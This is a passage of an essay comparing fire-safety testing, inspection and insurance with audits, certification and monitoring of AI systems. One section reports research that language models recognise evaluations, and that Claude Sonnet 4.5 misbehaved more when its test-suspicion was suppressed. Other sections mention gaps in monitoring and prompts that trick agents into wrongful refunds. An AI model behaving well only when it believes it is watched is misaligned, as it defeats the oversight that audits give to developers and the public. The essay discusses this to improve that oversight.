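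Finally, the developer usually decides who may test its model, because outside evaluators need access that only the developer can give, especially before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes developers granting this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry about not being invited back, even if the developer pays no fee.

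### Certificates for AI products

Companies that sell AI agents can already get a certificate to show customers. AIUC-1 comes from the AI Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for AI agents. It covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. An outside audit firm checks that the seller has the required safeguards, and testers try to make the agent misbehave, for instance by tricking it into leaking data. The certificate lasts a year, and the seller has to repeat the technical tests every three months to keep it. Repeated tests handle changes to the agent better than a single test would, though an agent can change many times in three months.

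UL 3115 comes from the laboratory tradition. It is an "outline of investigation", a document UL uses to evaluate products before a full consensus standard exists. According to UL Solutions (2026), it covers how AI systems are used, where people need to oversee them, and how to manage the risks from wrong or unintended outputs. It applies to products that contain AI, so it addresses how the AI is deployed as well as the underlying model.

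Bruce Johnson and Robert Marshall, fire experts at UL Solutions, write that inspectors already use AI to summarise codes and write checklists, and warn that its answers may rest on outdated rules without any sign of it. To certify an assistant for inspectors, an evaluator would have to check that it uses the right edition of the code for each town, along with any local amendments. In Irving, Texas, for example, the model code gives the wrong minimum height for a high-rise because the city has amended it. The assistant would also have to keep up whenever a council adopts a new edition, so the result of a thorough test in March could be wrong by June even if the assistant had not changed.

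Fire ratings are measured in minutes in a standard furnace, so architects can compare products across manufacturers and codes can require a minimum. Neither AI certificate has an equivalent unit. A buyer learns that an agent met a list of requirements, but not how much attack it can withstand before it fails. Someone could invent a unit, such as the hours a skilled attacker needs to make an agent break its limits. But attackers improve while a furnace at 945 °C stays the same, so an agent's rating could become outdated.

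### Auditing the developer

Brundage and more than forty co-authors propose frontier AI audits, a more demanding check for the companies that train the most capable models. A third party would rigorously verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have secure access to non-public information, including model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

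The audit would cover the whole company. This is the right lesson from Grenfell, where a company could present an accurate test result misleadingly. The audit would also include models that a developer uses only internally, which product certificates don't cover. The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

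Brundage and colleagues also want to grade the audits, so that readers know how much confidence each deserves:

| Assurance level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on the company's own information | Proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More access to private information and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
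| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The manufacturers of the products used on Grenfell Tower would have had a good chance of deceiving an auditor at the first level. Deceiving one at the second level would have been harder, since an auditor with access to Arconic's files could have read Southgate's email. But by the proposal's own grading, nobody can yet promise to catch a frontier developer that is determined to cheat.

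Several other features of the proposal would have helped with cladding. Auditors would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions no longer held, so a result like Kingspan's from 2005 would have expired when the product changed. Standard terms of engagement would keep developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. The proposal also calls for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

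Another body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would oversee the AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. British certifiers also had an overseer, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which the Grenfell inquiry criticised. The new body would probably miss the same things again if it mostly checked whether auditors followed their own procedures, so it would have to repeat some of the audits itself.

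The co-authors include people from organisations that evaluate AI models, from UL Solutions and from the AI Underwriting Company. They might gain from a rule that requires audits, but they also know better than most what developers let evaluators see. A more serious difficulty is that the proposal calls for many more auditors quickly, with no loss of quality, and building inspectors who can read a sprinkler plan took decades to train.

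### A wall does not know that it is being tested

An AI model can respond to signs that it is being tested, which makes it harder to test than a fire door even when the developer is honest and the auditor is independent. The steel and gypsum in a fire door behave the same way in a furnace whether or not anyone is measuring them.

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could find it in the code. A language model, by contrast, can learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it, because its training text includes many descriptions of AI tests and because tests tend to have a recognisable style.

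*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen test is rated more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of humans scored 0.92. The models in the study are now well behind the best available, so the results are more likely to understate the ability of today's models than to exaggerate it.

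A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently because of it. Anthropic looked for such a change in behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. In about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Researchers then suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with this suspicion, and in some of these experiments the model misbehaved more often. At least part of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on its treating them as tests.

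We can therefore conclude less from an AI model's passing score than from a wall's. A wall that survives 71 minutes in the furnace would do about the same in an identical fire next week. A model that behaves well in a test may behave well everywhere, or only in situations that look like tests. Its score would be the same either way, and only its later behavior in real use would show which is true.

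### Can anyone read a model's parts?

An engineer who doubts a furnace result can check it against the properties of the materials. Steel softens at a known temperature, and gypsum board releases water as it heats. The fire behaviour of polyethylene was well understood when Arconic sold the panels used on Grenfell Tower, so anyone who knew the panels contained it had reason to worry without a test. An AI developer can also look up every one of a model's billions of numbers, but it is hard to work out from them what the model will do.

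Recent work on interpretability gives some reason for hope. A neural network is made up of neurons, each of which produces a number that affects later neurons. Researchers have generally believed that a typical neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, so studying one alone would teach them little. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative outputs are counted separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

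If these results hold for the largest models, inspectors will have a much better list of parts but will still be some way from predicting behaviour. Cammarata's estimate concerns a single open model, and in a model with a million neurons the remaining tenth would be 100,000 neurons with no clear main job. A harmful tendency may also involve thousands of neurons that are each harmless on their own, like a heater and paint thinner that become dangerous when stored together. With current methods, researchers found enough of the relevant activity in Sonnet 4.5 to change its behaviour, but they learned what the change would do by running the model rather than predicting it from the model's internals.

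The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Burning the building a million times

Testing an AI model doesn't destroy it, which in one important way makes AI much easier to test than buildings. A laboratory destroys every wall it burns, so a manufacturer may get three or five results, or only one from the large wall test. Nobody can burn a finished tower to see how the cladding performs. An evaluator can run the same AI model thousands of times in an afternoon, changing one detail at a time.

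AI has a strong advantage in the number of tests that can be run. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Five perfect fire tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in two. For the shop's agent, 3,000 simulated conversations without a wrongful refund would put the rate below one in 1,000, which could still mean two wrongful refunds a day if the agent handles 2,000 conversations daily. Three million would put it below one in a million, or about one every sixteen months. At two cents a conversation, that would cost $60,000, which is a lot for a small shop but very little for the company that supplies agents to ten thousand shops.

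The equivalent of a factory inspection is also easier for AI. Inspectors visit factories because two doors from the same production line can differ. Copies of a model are identical, and a short digital fingerprint of the file is enough to show whether a supplier is still running the version that the evaluator tested. If every customer had been able to compare such a fingerprint, Kingspan could not have sold a changed product for years on an old test. The method works only if suppliers let customers see the fingerprint, and it does not cover the instructions and tools around the model.

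The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A fraudster may spend a week looking for the one sentence that gets a refund out of the agent, and testers would learn little about that risk from three million simulated ordinary customers. If the agent can recognise a simulation, even the failure rate for ordinary customers is in doubt.

The shop can reduce both problems. It can test a new version of the agent on last month's real conversations, with a dummy payment system that records refunds without paying them. Those conversations look real until the new agent gives a different answer from the old one. The shop can also pay people to attack the agent until they succeed. It could then let the new version handle one conversation in a hundred, keeping the daily limit on refunds, and compare the results with the simulation. If the agent refunds twice as much to live customers as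 it did in the tests, the shop has learned that its tests were wrong, at a cost of a few hundred dollars.

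## How often to inspect

Fire codes require repeat inspections because people keep changing a building after it passes its first one. A fire door's certificate records how the door performed in a furnace, but not whether somebody has since wedged it open.

### What changes after the first visit

A fire inspector mostly walks around and looks. In Chicago, inspectors check exit routes and their lighted signs, smoke detectors, sprinklers, hoses, electrical faults, and the storage of flammable materials. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Chicago Fire Department’s Annual Fire Prevention Inspections and Tests*, published in October 2025, describes inspectors working without a checklist as they looked for blocked stairs and broken exit signs in public areas and machine rooms. Fire departments disagree about whether checklists help, because an inspector with a list may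 look only for what is on it.

Buildings become less safe for ordinary reasons. Customers let friends into a club through the back door without paying, so the owner chains the door. A neighbour complains about the music, so the owner glues foam to the ceiling. A smoke detector keeps going off when the cook makes toast, so someone takes out the battery. Each change saves money or trouble immediately and does no harm until there is a fire.

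*Code Enforcement*, Coffman's article in the trade magazine Fire Engineering, lists six American disasters between 1903 and 2003, one in a theatre and five in clubs, that together killed more than 1,400 people. The exits were locked, blocked or inadequate in all six. Five were fires, and in the other, at the E2 club, the crowd was running from pepper spray.

If a fault appears at a random moment and is corrected only after an inspector visits, it lasts on average for half the time between visits. That is six months with yearly inspections and eighteen months with one every three years. NFPA 1730, the NFPA's standard for fire prevention offices, sets a minimum of one visit every year for high-risk buildings, every two years for moderate-risk ones and every three years for low-risk ones. Cities can set stricter intervals by law, and Chicago requires a yearly visit to nearly every building of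 more than one storey except small residential ones.

Fire protection equipment has its own inspection and testing schedules, because an inspector cannot see from the floor whether a pipe is full of rust. Under the NFPA's standards, specialists test smoke detectors every year, look inside sprinkler pipes every five years, and send samples of ordinary sprinkler heads to a laboratory once the heads are fifty years old. Chicago requires owners to hire licensed contractors to test sprinklers, fire pumps and hose connections every year and report the results to the city. In 2022, the city received reports for only about 74 percent of the premises with sprinklers. When auditors recommended a procedure for dealing with the rest, the fire department replied that it already sent automatic reminders and could take no corrective action.

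### Do inspections prevent fires?

The main American evidence is nearly fifty years old. In 1978 the NFPA and the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, published a comparison of 17 cities and one county, counting only fires that caused more than $5,000 of damage. According to Coffman, places that did not inspect nearly all their public buildings had much higher losses and more than twice the fire rate of places that did. Among places that carried out inspections, fire rates were lower where ordinary fire crews did most of them than where only specialist inspectors did. The researchers thought this was because the crews were more numerous and got to more buildings.

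The same study found that only 4 to 8 percent of the fires came from hazards that an inspector could have seen and corrected. Another 40 to 60 percent came from carelessness, foolish acts or mechanical failure. Suppose a city without inspections has 100 fires a year. Removing every visible hazard would prevent about eight, leaving 92, but the study implies that a similar city with inspections would have fewer than 50.

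The researchers suggested that regular visits make people more careful, and fires caused by carelessness were much rarer where inspectors visited every year. This is plausible because a restaurant owner who expects a visit may clean the grease out of the kitchen duct as well as unlock the door. But a city that pays for yearly inspections may also have newer buildings, richer owners or less heavy industry, and the study covered only 18 places, too few to allow for all these differences. A city could learn more by choosing at random which buildings to visit first and then comparing the number of fires in the two groups.

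Inspections can also work by deterrence. *Fire Code Inspection and Compliance*, an article in the journal Decision Analysis, models inspection as a game between the inspection agency and the building owner. It compares a version in which the agency chooses its strategy first and the owner responds with one in which a single planner decides for both, and examines the conditions under which the agency inspects and the owner complies.

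An example shows why those conditions may not hold. Suppose a club owner could stop people sneaking in by paying a doorman $150 a night for 100 nights a year, or could chain the back door for nothing. The chain saves $15,000 a year. Even if an inspector came once a year and always fined the owner $2,000 for the chain, the owner would still gain $13,000. In practice the gain is larger, because the inspector may come on a day when the door is unchained, and many cities fine only owners who ignore an order to fix the problem. Closing the club for a month could easily cost the owner more than $15,000, so the threat of closure is likely to matter more than the fine. Many owners also keep their exits clear because they don't want their customers to die.

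### Chicago's missing buildings

Chicago mostly failed to follow its yearly inspection rule. The city's Office of Inspector General examined records, as of November 2022, for 59,313 buildings and commercial tenant spaces. Inspectors had visited 16.8 percent of them in the previous twelve months, and had not visited 47.1 percent for at least five years. The pandemic explains part of this, but inspections had already fallen by about a quarter between 2012 and 2019. The department would have needed to make more than four times as many visits as it did in 2022 to meet the rule.

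About 20 percent of building inspections and 13 percent of tenant inspections found a violation. If the places nobody had visited for five years were no worse than the others, roughly 3,600 to 5,600 of them had violations the city did not know about.

The situation was worse than the auditors reported, because they counted only places inspected at least once since 2011. Staff knew of buildings that had never been entered in the database and had never had a yearly inspection. The database also listed buildings that no longer existed, so staff checked Google Maps before setting out.

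The fire department had also deliberately not inspected residential buildings of more than three storeys for thirty or forty years, because it believed that the city's Department of Buildings did so. The Department of Buildings told the auditors that it checked those buildings against the building code, not the fire code. The fire department still maintains that those buildings are the Department of Buildings' responsibility.

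Inspectors who found a violation did not always confirm the repair. Owners have 15 days to correct a fault, but the first return visit came a median of 5.2 months and an average of nine months after the failed inspection. Inspectors returned sooner for some faults, such as a dead fire alarm in a school. But even if Chicago had made every yearly visit, a typical fault could have existed for six months before an inspector found it and for nine more before anyone came back.

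A consulting firm had reported many of these problems to the city in 2004. The fire department's current managers told the auditors that they had never seen the firm's report.

### Six years without a visit

In the early hours of January 1, 2026, a fire in the basement of Le Constellation, a bar in the Swiss ski resort of Crans-Montana, killed 41 people and injured 115. Investigators suspect that customers held sparkling candles too close to soundproofing foam on the ceiling.

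Cantonal law required an inspection every year. The municipality inspected the bar in 2016, 2018 and 2019, and admitted five days after the fire that it had not done so since. Swissinfo's *Swiss bar that caught fire had not been inspected since 2019* reports that the mayor blamed the bar's operator for a reckless attitude to risk and said the municipal security service had never received an alert about the bar.

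Lack of staff is the obvious explanation for the missed checks. PlanetSKI's *Crans-Montana Bar Not Safety Checked for Five Years* (2026) quotes the mayor as saying that five people were responsible for more than 10,000 buildings. They made 1,430 fire safety checks in 2025, but only 113 were periodic checks, the kind the bar had not received. An internal audit in 2023 had already found that the municipality had too few people and too little time for the work, according to Swissinfo's *Crans-Montana safety inspection problems ‘known before fire’*. The municipality says that acting on the audit would not have prevented the fire.

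But most of the 10,000 buildings were not crowded bars. The municipality later sent an outside firm to inspect all 128 public venues in the area. At one a day, a single inspector could visit them all in about six months. The safety officer, who took up the post in May 2024, told prosecutors that the main problem was a change in the computer system that tracked tasks and deadlines, Swissinfo reports. If so, the municipality had lost track of which visits were overdue, as Chicago had.

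### Would an inspector have noticed the foam?

Inspectors had several chances to notice it. The security officer of Chermignon, the village responsible for the bar until a merger in 2017, told prosecutors that the bar opened in December 2015 without a proper inspection. World Radio Switzerland's *Crans-Montana bar missed crucial checks* reports that the officer approved the bar from the plans alone, visited once two months later and never went down to the basement. Inspections in 2018 and 2019 also missed the danger. According to To Vima's *Crans-Montana club had no safety checks for five years*, the 2019 inspection found the ceiling acceptable.

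Officials disagree about whether inspectors were supposed to check the ceiling. The mayor said that the law did not require checks of soundproofing material. The canton's head of security replied that the list of required checks clearly included it, The Jerusalem Post reported. In September 2025, less than four months before the fire, a specialist firm examined the bar's acoustics. It confirmed that the bar met the noise rules and reported no other problem.

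Training may be part of the reason. Le News' *Fire safety inspectors training varies sharply across Switzerland* (2026) explains that the canton of Fribourg requires inspectors of public venues to take a week-long course and an exam. Valais, which includes Crans-Montana, requires no basic training, only at least one day of instruction a year.

Six more visits of the same quality would therefore probably have left the foam where it was. They might have helped with the other main danger, the rear door, which the bar's plans listed as an emergency exit. It did not meet the rules and was locked on the night of the fire. An inspector can check whether a door is locked without knowing anything about foam, but one who came on a weekday morning might have found it unlocked.

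Valais has since inspected much more. blue News' *Results following the catastrophic fire* (2026) reports that the canton received 1,704 inspection reports in the first half of the year, and that fewer than 5 percent identified deficiencies. That is far below Chicago's failure rate, but the Swiss figure seems to cover only cases serious enough for the cantonal fire authority to step in. Owners who had heard about the fire may also have cleared their exits before inspectors came.

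The criminal investigation now covers 17 people, including the bar's two owners, eight current or former elected officials and seven current or former municipal employees, according to La Télé's *Crans-Montana : un nouvel accusé coopère dans l’enquête sur l’incendie* (2026). All are accused of causing death, injury and fire by negligence, and one owner is also accused of forging documents. Le News' *Crans-Montana fire* (2026) describes messages from 2019 that suggest the owners knew sparklers could set the bar alight and that have raised the question of heavier charges. Prosecutors questioned one owner alone on December 2 and expect to question several of the accused together early in 2027. Nobody has yet stood trial. La Télé's *Crans-Montana : Jessica Moretti entendue seule à Sion* (2026) reports that a lawyer for some of the victims complained that there was still no expert report nearly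 a year after the fire.

### Choosing which buildings to visit

A fire department that cannot inspect every building every year can schedule inspections by risk. It estimates how likely a fire is in each building and how many people it could hurt, then visits the riskiest buildings most often. A town with 100 high-risk buildings, 300 moderate-risk and 600 low-risk would need 1,000 inspections a year to visit them all annually. At the NFPA's minimum intervals of one year for high-risk buildings, two for moderate and three for low, it would need 450. The Chicago auditors suggested this kind of risk assessment as an alternative to the yearly rule. The fire department answered that it could not use the NFPA's standard as a guide because the city council had not adopted it.

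Some cities use software to estimate fire risk. In *Firebird*, Madaio and colleagues (2016) describe a system they built with Atlanta's fire department. It learned from past fires and property records, and gave risk scores to about 5,000 buildings. At its best, it identified about 71 percent of the buildings that later had fires, and the other 29 percent would have been ranked low.

A risk score can only reflect what the city already knows. City records listed the Ghost Ship in Oakland as a warehouse, so a system using them would have sent inspectors elsewhere. A building that nobody inspects also has no violations on file, so it can look safer every year. And a system trained to predict fires doesn't necessarily predict deaths. A kitchen that has a small fire every winter could score higher than a basement bar that has never had a fire.

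Three additions reduce the danger. Inspectors can respond to complaints, although these arrive only if someone recognises the problem. They can check every similar building after a disaster, as many American departments did with nightclubs after the Station fire. And a department can reserve, say, a tenth of its visits for buildings picked at random. If a fifth of those rated safe turn out to have blocked exits, the department learns before a fire that its scores are wrong.

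### A calendar for AI

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). With a fixed schedule, auditors don't have to wait for someone to notice a problem. Chicago's experience shows that requiring annual inspections by law does not guarantee that they happen. But there are only a few large frontier developers, so a missing audit would be much easier to spot than a missing inspection among 59,313.

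An AI system can change a lot in a year, though. Suppose the online shop's refund agent passes an audit in January. In March the supplier replaces the underlying model. In May the shop lets the agent charge customers' saved cards, and in June a manager rewrites its instructions. By the next audit in January, the agent will have been running for months with a different model, new instructions and more power than it had when it passed.

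Fire codes deal with sudden changes by requiring permits, so that an owner who installs a new alarm or converts a house into a care home sets off an inspection without waiting for the next regular one. The shop could work in the same way:

| What happens | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model version | Repeats its standard test conversations before switching |
| The shop connects a new tool | Lists everything the agent can now reach, including through other agents |
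| The shop grants a new permission, such as charging cards | Pays outsiders to try to misuse it, and sets a daily limit |
| A year passes with no change | Carries out a full review anyway |

At two cents each, the 3,000 simulated conversations in the first row cost $60, so the shop can afford to repeat them for every version. A fire department can't repeat its inspections that often, because each visit takes an inspector a morning. The check in the third row is expensive because it needs skilled people, but a shop only needs it when it grants a new permission, which is rare.

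An inspection triggered by a change depends on someone reporting the change. Oakland had received complaints about the Ghost Ship, but nobody applied for the permit that would have notified the fire inspectors automatically. Changes to AI systems are easier to detect, because connecting an agent to a payment system leaves a record and a new model version has a different digital fingerprint. A harder problem is that suppliers make many small changes, and if each one required a full review, they would soon describe every change as minor. The rule could instead require automatic tests for every change, and a full review only when a change adds permissions or the test results drop.

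Some dangers also appear without any change to the model, tools or permissions. For example, customers may discover a sentence that makes the agent pay refunds it should refuse, and share it online. The locked door at Le Constellation was a similar danger, because locking a door doesn't require a permit. This is why the last row of the table matters even for a shop that reports every change.

### Watching all the time

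Software can also watch an AI agent continuously, which no fire department could do with a bar. Continuous monitoring is more like a smoke alarm than an inspection, because it shortens the time it takes to notice trouble that has already begun. A smoke alarm on the ceiling of Le Constellation would not have sounded on any night before the fire, despite the foam above it and the rear door being out of order. In the same way, a monitor that watches for wrongful refunds will not detect that the agent has permission to delete the customer database if the agent has never tried to. Somebody has to go through the list of permissions and ask why that one is there.

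Monitoring systems need inspection too. In October 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had been using to monitor its own AI agents. Technicians test a smoke detector by holding artificial smoke under it. The shop could do the equivalent by having an employee arrange a fake wrongful refund once a month, without warning whoever handles the alerts, and recording how long it takes someone to stop it. That would test the people as well as the software, since a working monitor is useless if its alerts go to the inbox of someone who has left.

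### Who should employ the inspectors?

Fire departments offer two models of inspection. Chicago employs its own building inspectors but leaves sprinkler testing to contractors whom the owners hire and pay.

Public inspectors don't depend on owners for their income, but they depend on politicians. Coffman warns that a fire chief may remove an inspector, or a mayor may cut the budget, after angry complaints from business owners. A 2023 audit criticised the municipality of Crans-Montana for putting candidates' personal and political connections above their competence in hiring. Contractors can handle far more work, but they have the same reason to please their customers as the laboratories that tested cladding did. They also can't force a reluctant owner to book a test.

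For AI, the choice can depend on how many places need inspecting. There are few enough frontier developers that a government could employ its own inspectors for them, if it pays salaries that can compete with the developers'. There are too many shops using AI agents to handle refunds for inspectors to visit them all, so it would make more sense to inspect the suppliers. One visit to a company that provides the same agent to ten thousand shops covers the part they share. Each shop would still have to check the permissions and limits it sets for the agent, perhaps with a hired contractor.

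Inspectors also need a right to enter. American fire inspectors who are refused entry can ask a court for an administrative warrant, which is easier to get than a criminal search warrant because they don't have to suspect a crime. Without a similar power, an AI inspector could see only what the developer chose to show, like the officer in Chermignon who approved a bar from its plans. The inspector should first ask for a complete list of models and agents, including those that only the company's staff use, because Chicago's worst gaps were buildings missing from the list. The inspector would then need the record of changes, the permissions, the log of alerts, and a working copy of the system to test.

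Such access creates risks. An inspector who can copy a frontier model could leak it or have it stolen, so the tests should probably run on the developer's computers. Customers' conversations need protection too. American fire codes generally exempt private homes from routine inspection, partly because of constitutional limits on searches, although inspectors may respond to a complaint. AI inspectors can do much of their work within a similar limit. At the shop, the inspector can compare the agent's permissions with its job, add up the refunds in the payment system, and time the response to a fake refund without opening any customer's messages.

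## Insurers as rule-makers

Insurance companies inspect buildings, as fire departments do. An insurer may send its own engineer to look at the sprinklers and the stacks of cardboard. Unlike the city, the insurer pays if the building burns, and it can make demands without waiting for a law.

### A mill owner asks for a lower price

In the 1830s Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, made the mill harder to burn and asked for a lower premium. The insurer refused, because it charged careful and careless mills much the same. In 1835 Allen and other mill owners founded a mutual, an insurance company that belongs to its customers. Members paid a premium in advance and got back whatever the company did not spend on claims and expenses. If one member's mill burned, the others got less money back, so they cared how safe each other's mills were. This company and others like it came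 to be known as factory mutuals. They sent inspectors, turned away mills that did not meet their standards, and later pushed their members to install sprinklers.

An ordinary insurer can regulate its customers in the same way. It first decides whether to cover a building, and a refusal is a heavy penalty because banks rarely lend against uninsured buildings. If it accepts the building, it can set conditions, such as keeping the sprinklers switched on, and charge less if the building is safer. During the year it can send an engineer, and raise the price or end the cover if the owner ignores the engineer's report. It can also study its claims to learn what starts fires, and pay for research.

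A lower premium persuades owners to install sprinklers only if the discount is large enough. If sprinklers cost $50,000 and cut the premium from $20,000 a year to $12,000, they pay for themselves in a little over six years. That may persuade an owner who plans to stay, but not one who plans to sell in three years.

### Refusing to insure Chicago

In July 1874, less than three years after the Great Fire, another fire in Chicago burned 47 acres, destroyed 812 structures and killed 20 people, according to NAFI's *Chicago Fire of 1874*. The National Board of Fire Underwriters demanded changes to the city's fire prevention and firefighting, and in October it urged its members to cancel all their policies in Chicago. Many stopped selling insurance there and returned only after the city had begun to act.

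The insurers also had their own buildings to protect. The Architecture Professor's *The Chicago Fire of July 14, 1874* (2020) explains that insurers had taken over many properties in the rebuilt business district from owners who had defaulted. The fire stopped just short of that district when it reached new buildings with thicker walls.

The Board could threaten a whole city because its members collected over 90 percent of American insurance premiums by 1875, as Crawford and Goh report. A single company that left Chicago would only have lost its customers to rivals. The Board also gave Chicago a list of changes to make, so the city had a way to get its insurance back.

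### Paying for a laboratory

Insurers also considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 before hiring William Henry Merrill to inspect its wiring. The fair ran without a major electrical fire, and two insurers' associations then paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1895 Merrill's team of three ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The National Board later became the main funder, and by 1916 the budget was $300,000 a year.

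Insurers had to share the cost of testing because any company could use the results. If one insurer had paid to find out which lamps started fires, its competitors could have avoided the same lamps without paying.

Manufacturers also paid Merrill's laboratory to inspect their products because buyers trusted its label, and these fees became its main source of income. According to Crawford and Goh, the laboratory issued 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month in 1923. The same arrangement went wrong with the cladding on Grenfell Tower, where certifiers depended on the manufacturers' fees. But insurers were among the main users of Merrill's results and lost money if the laboratory passed a dangerous product, whereas the architects who relied on British cladding certificates did not pay for the fires.

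### How a town gets its score

The National Board's engineers had been inspecting cities since the Baltimore fire, and in 1915 the Board published a schedule for grading them. Its descendant is the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, uses to score American communities. The Texas Department of Insurance lists the points:

| What the inspectors score | Most points |
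|---|---|
| Fire department | 50 |
| Water supply | 40 |
| Emergency communications | 10 |
| Community risk reduction | 5.5 |

The maximum score is 105.5, except in Texas, which adds up to 4.26 points for training and technology. A community that scores 90 or more is in Class 1. Each ten-point band below that adds one to the class number, up to Class 10. Verisk says Class 10 communities do not meet its minimum criteria.

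Suppose a town gets 32 points for its fire department, 31 for water, 8 for communications and 3 for risk reduction. Its total of 74 puts it in Class 3. If buying a new pumper adds six points, the town moves up to Class 2, and insurers may charge its residents less. Five more points would leave it in Class 3.

Verisk's community risk reduction category covers fire prevention, public education and fire investigation. It makes up about 5 percent of a town's total score, so a town that stopped inspecting its buildings would lose at most 5.5 points. Nearly all the rest is for firefighting. NC OSFM, the office of North Carolina's state fire marshal, explains that the schedule counts only features that reduce property losses. A second staircase might save lives, but it adds nothing to the town's score. Property insurers pay for damage to buildings, so they reward measures that reduce those claims.

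The Insurance Services Office grades building codes separately. Its inspectors collect over 1,200 pieces of information on how well a community adopts and enforces up-to-date codes, and insurers use that grade too.

### The 11-to-1 figure

Trout and colleagues, in their proposal for insuring AI agents, write that the discounts exist because the schedules work. Their evidence is a widely quoted finding that modern building codes save $11 for every dollar they cost. It comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020), which compares buildings that meet the 2018 codes with buildings that meet the standards of about 1990. For each year of new construction, the study gives these figures:

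| Hazard | Extra cost | Later savings |
|---|---|---|
| River floods | $90 million | $550 million |
| Hurricane wind | $540 million | $5.6 billion |
| Earthquakes | $600 million | $7 billion |

Together that is about $13.2 billion saved at a cost of $1.2 billion, or roughly 11 to 1. The study does not cover ordinary building fires, and its table marks this comparison "not applicable" for wildfires. The institute estimated that a separate wildfire code saves about $4 for each dollar spent in the places where it made sense.

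The 11-to-1 figure is therefore not evidence about fire. It also measures the effects of codes, not whether insurers' discounts lead towns to adopt them. The case for fire codes has to rest on other evidence, such as the sprinkler tests after the Station nightclub fire.

### Why an insurer may not bother

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has long doubted that insurers make good regulators. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), which he wrote with the law professor Kenneth Abraham, argues that insurers prevent much less harm than their supporters think.

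One reason is competition. An insurer that sends engineers and insists on repairs has higher costs and annoys more customers than one that only asks for a signature. In a year with few fires, the careless insurer looks like the better business.

It is also cheaper for an insurer to exclude a danger than to reduce it. The insurer changes a paragraph in the policy, and the danger remains, but the customer now bears the loss.

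Insurers can also earn more when fire losses are higher. Suppose that in a typical year a company collects $100 million in premiums, pays $60 million in claims, spends $35 million on its staff and offices, and keeps $5 million. If fires and claims fall by half, the company keeps an extra $30 million until prices adjust. But if competitors or state regulators then force it to halve its premiums and expenses, it collects $50 million and keeps $2.5 million, half its original profit. This may explain why some nineteenth-century fire insurers seem not to have minded high losses.

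The mutuals avoided this problem, since their customers and their owners were the same people.

### What happened with cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts for using them, and update their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could.

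Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that insurers have not played this role in cybersecurity. Insurers mostly send their customers a questionnaire. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, and still have old accounts without it. Because checking security properly is expensive, most insurers set the price by the company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays the same. Insurers also struggle to predict losses because many attacks go unreported and attackers change their methods. A surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, caught the industry by surprise in 2019 and 2020.

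Insurers may avoid keeping detailed records of an attack, because people who sue the customer could obtain them. Many insurers also don't cover attacks by foreign states.

There is evidence on the other side. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 percent for good security. In Germany, losses at insured businesses rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with about 250 percent across the economy. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the share of premiums spent on claims varied more in 2020 than in 2019, with the gap between the best and worst quarters of the group growing from 53 percentage points to 74.

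Trout and colleagues credit careful choice of customers, required safeguards and good advice. Only the safeguards and advice make anyone safer, because an insurer that turns away badly protected companies has fewer claims but leaves those companies badly protected. The German businesses that bought insurance may already have been more careful, although a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers can name it in a contract and check for it fairly cheaply, as they can with sprinklers. They seem good at spreading such measures but much weaker at judging whether a complicated system is safe as a whole.

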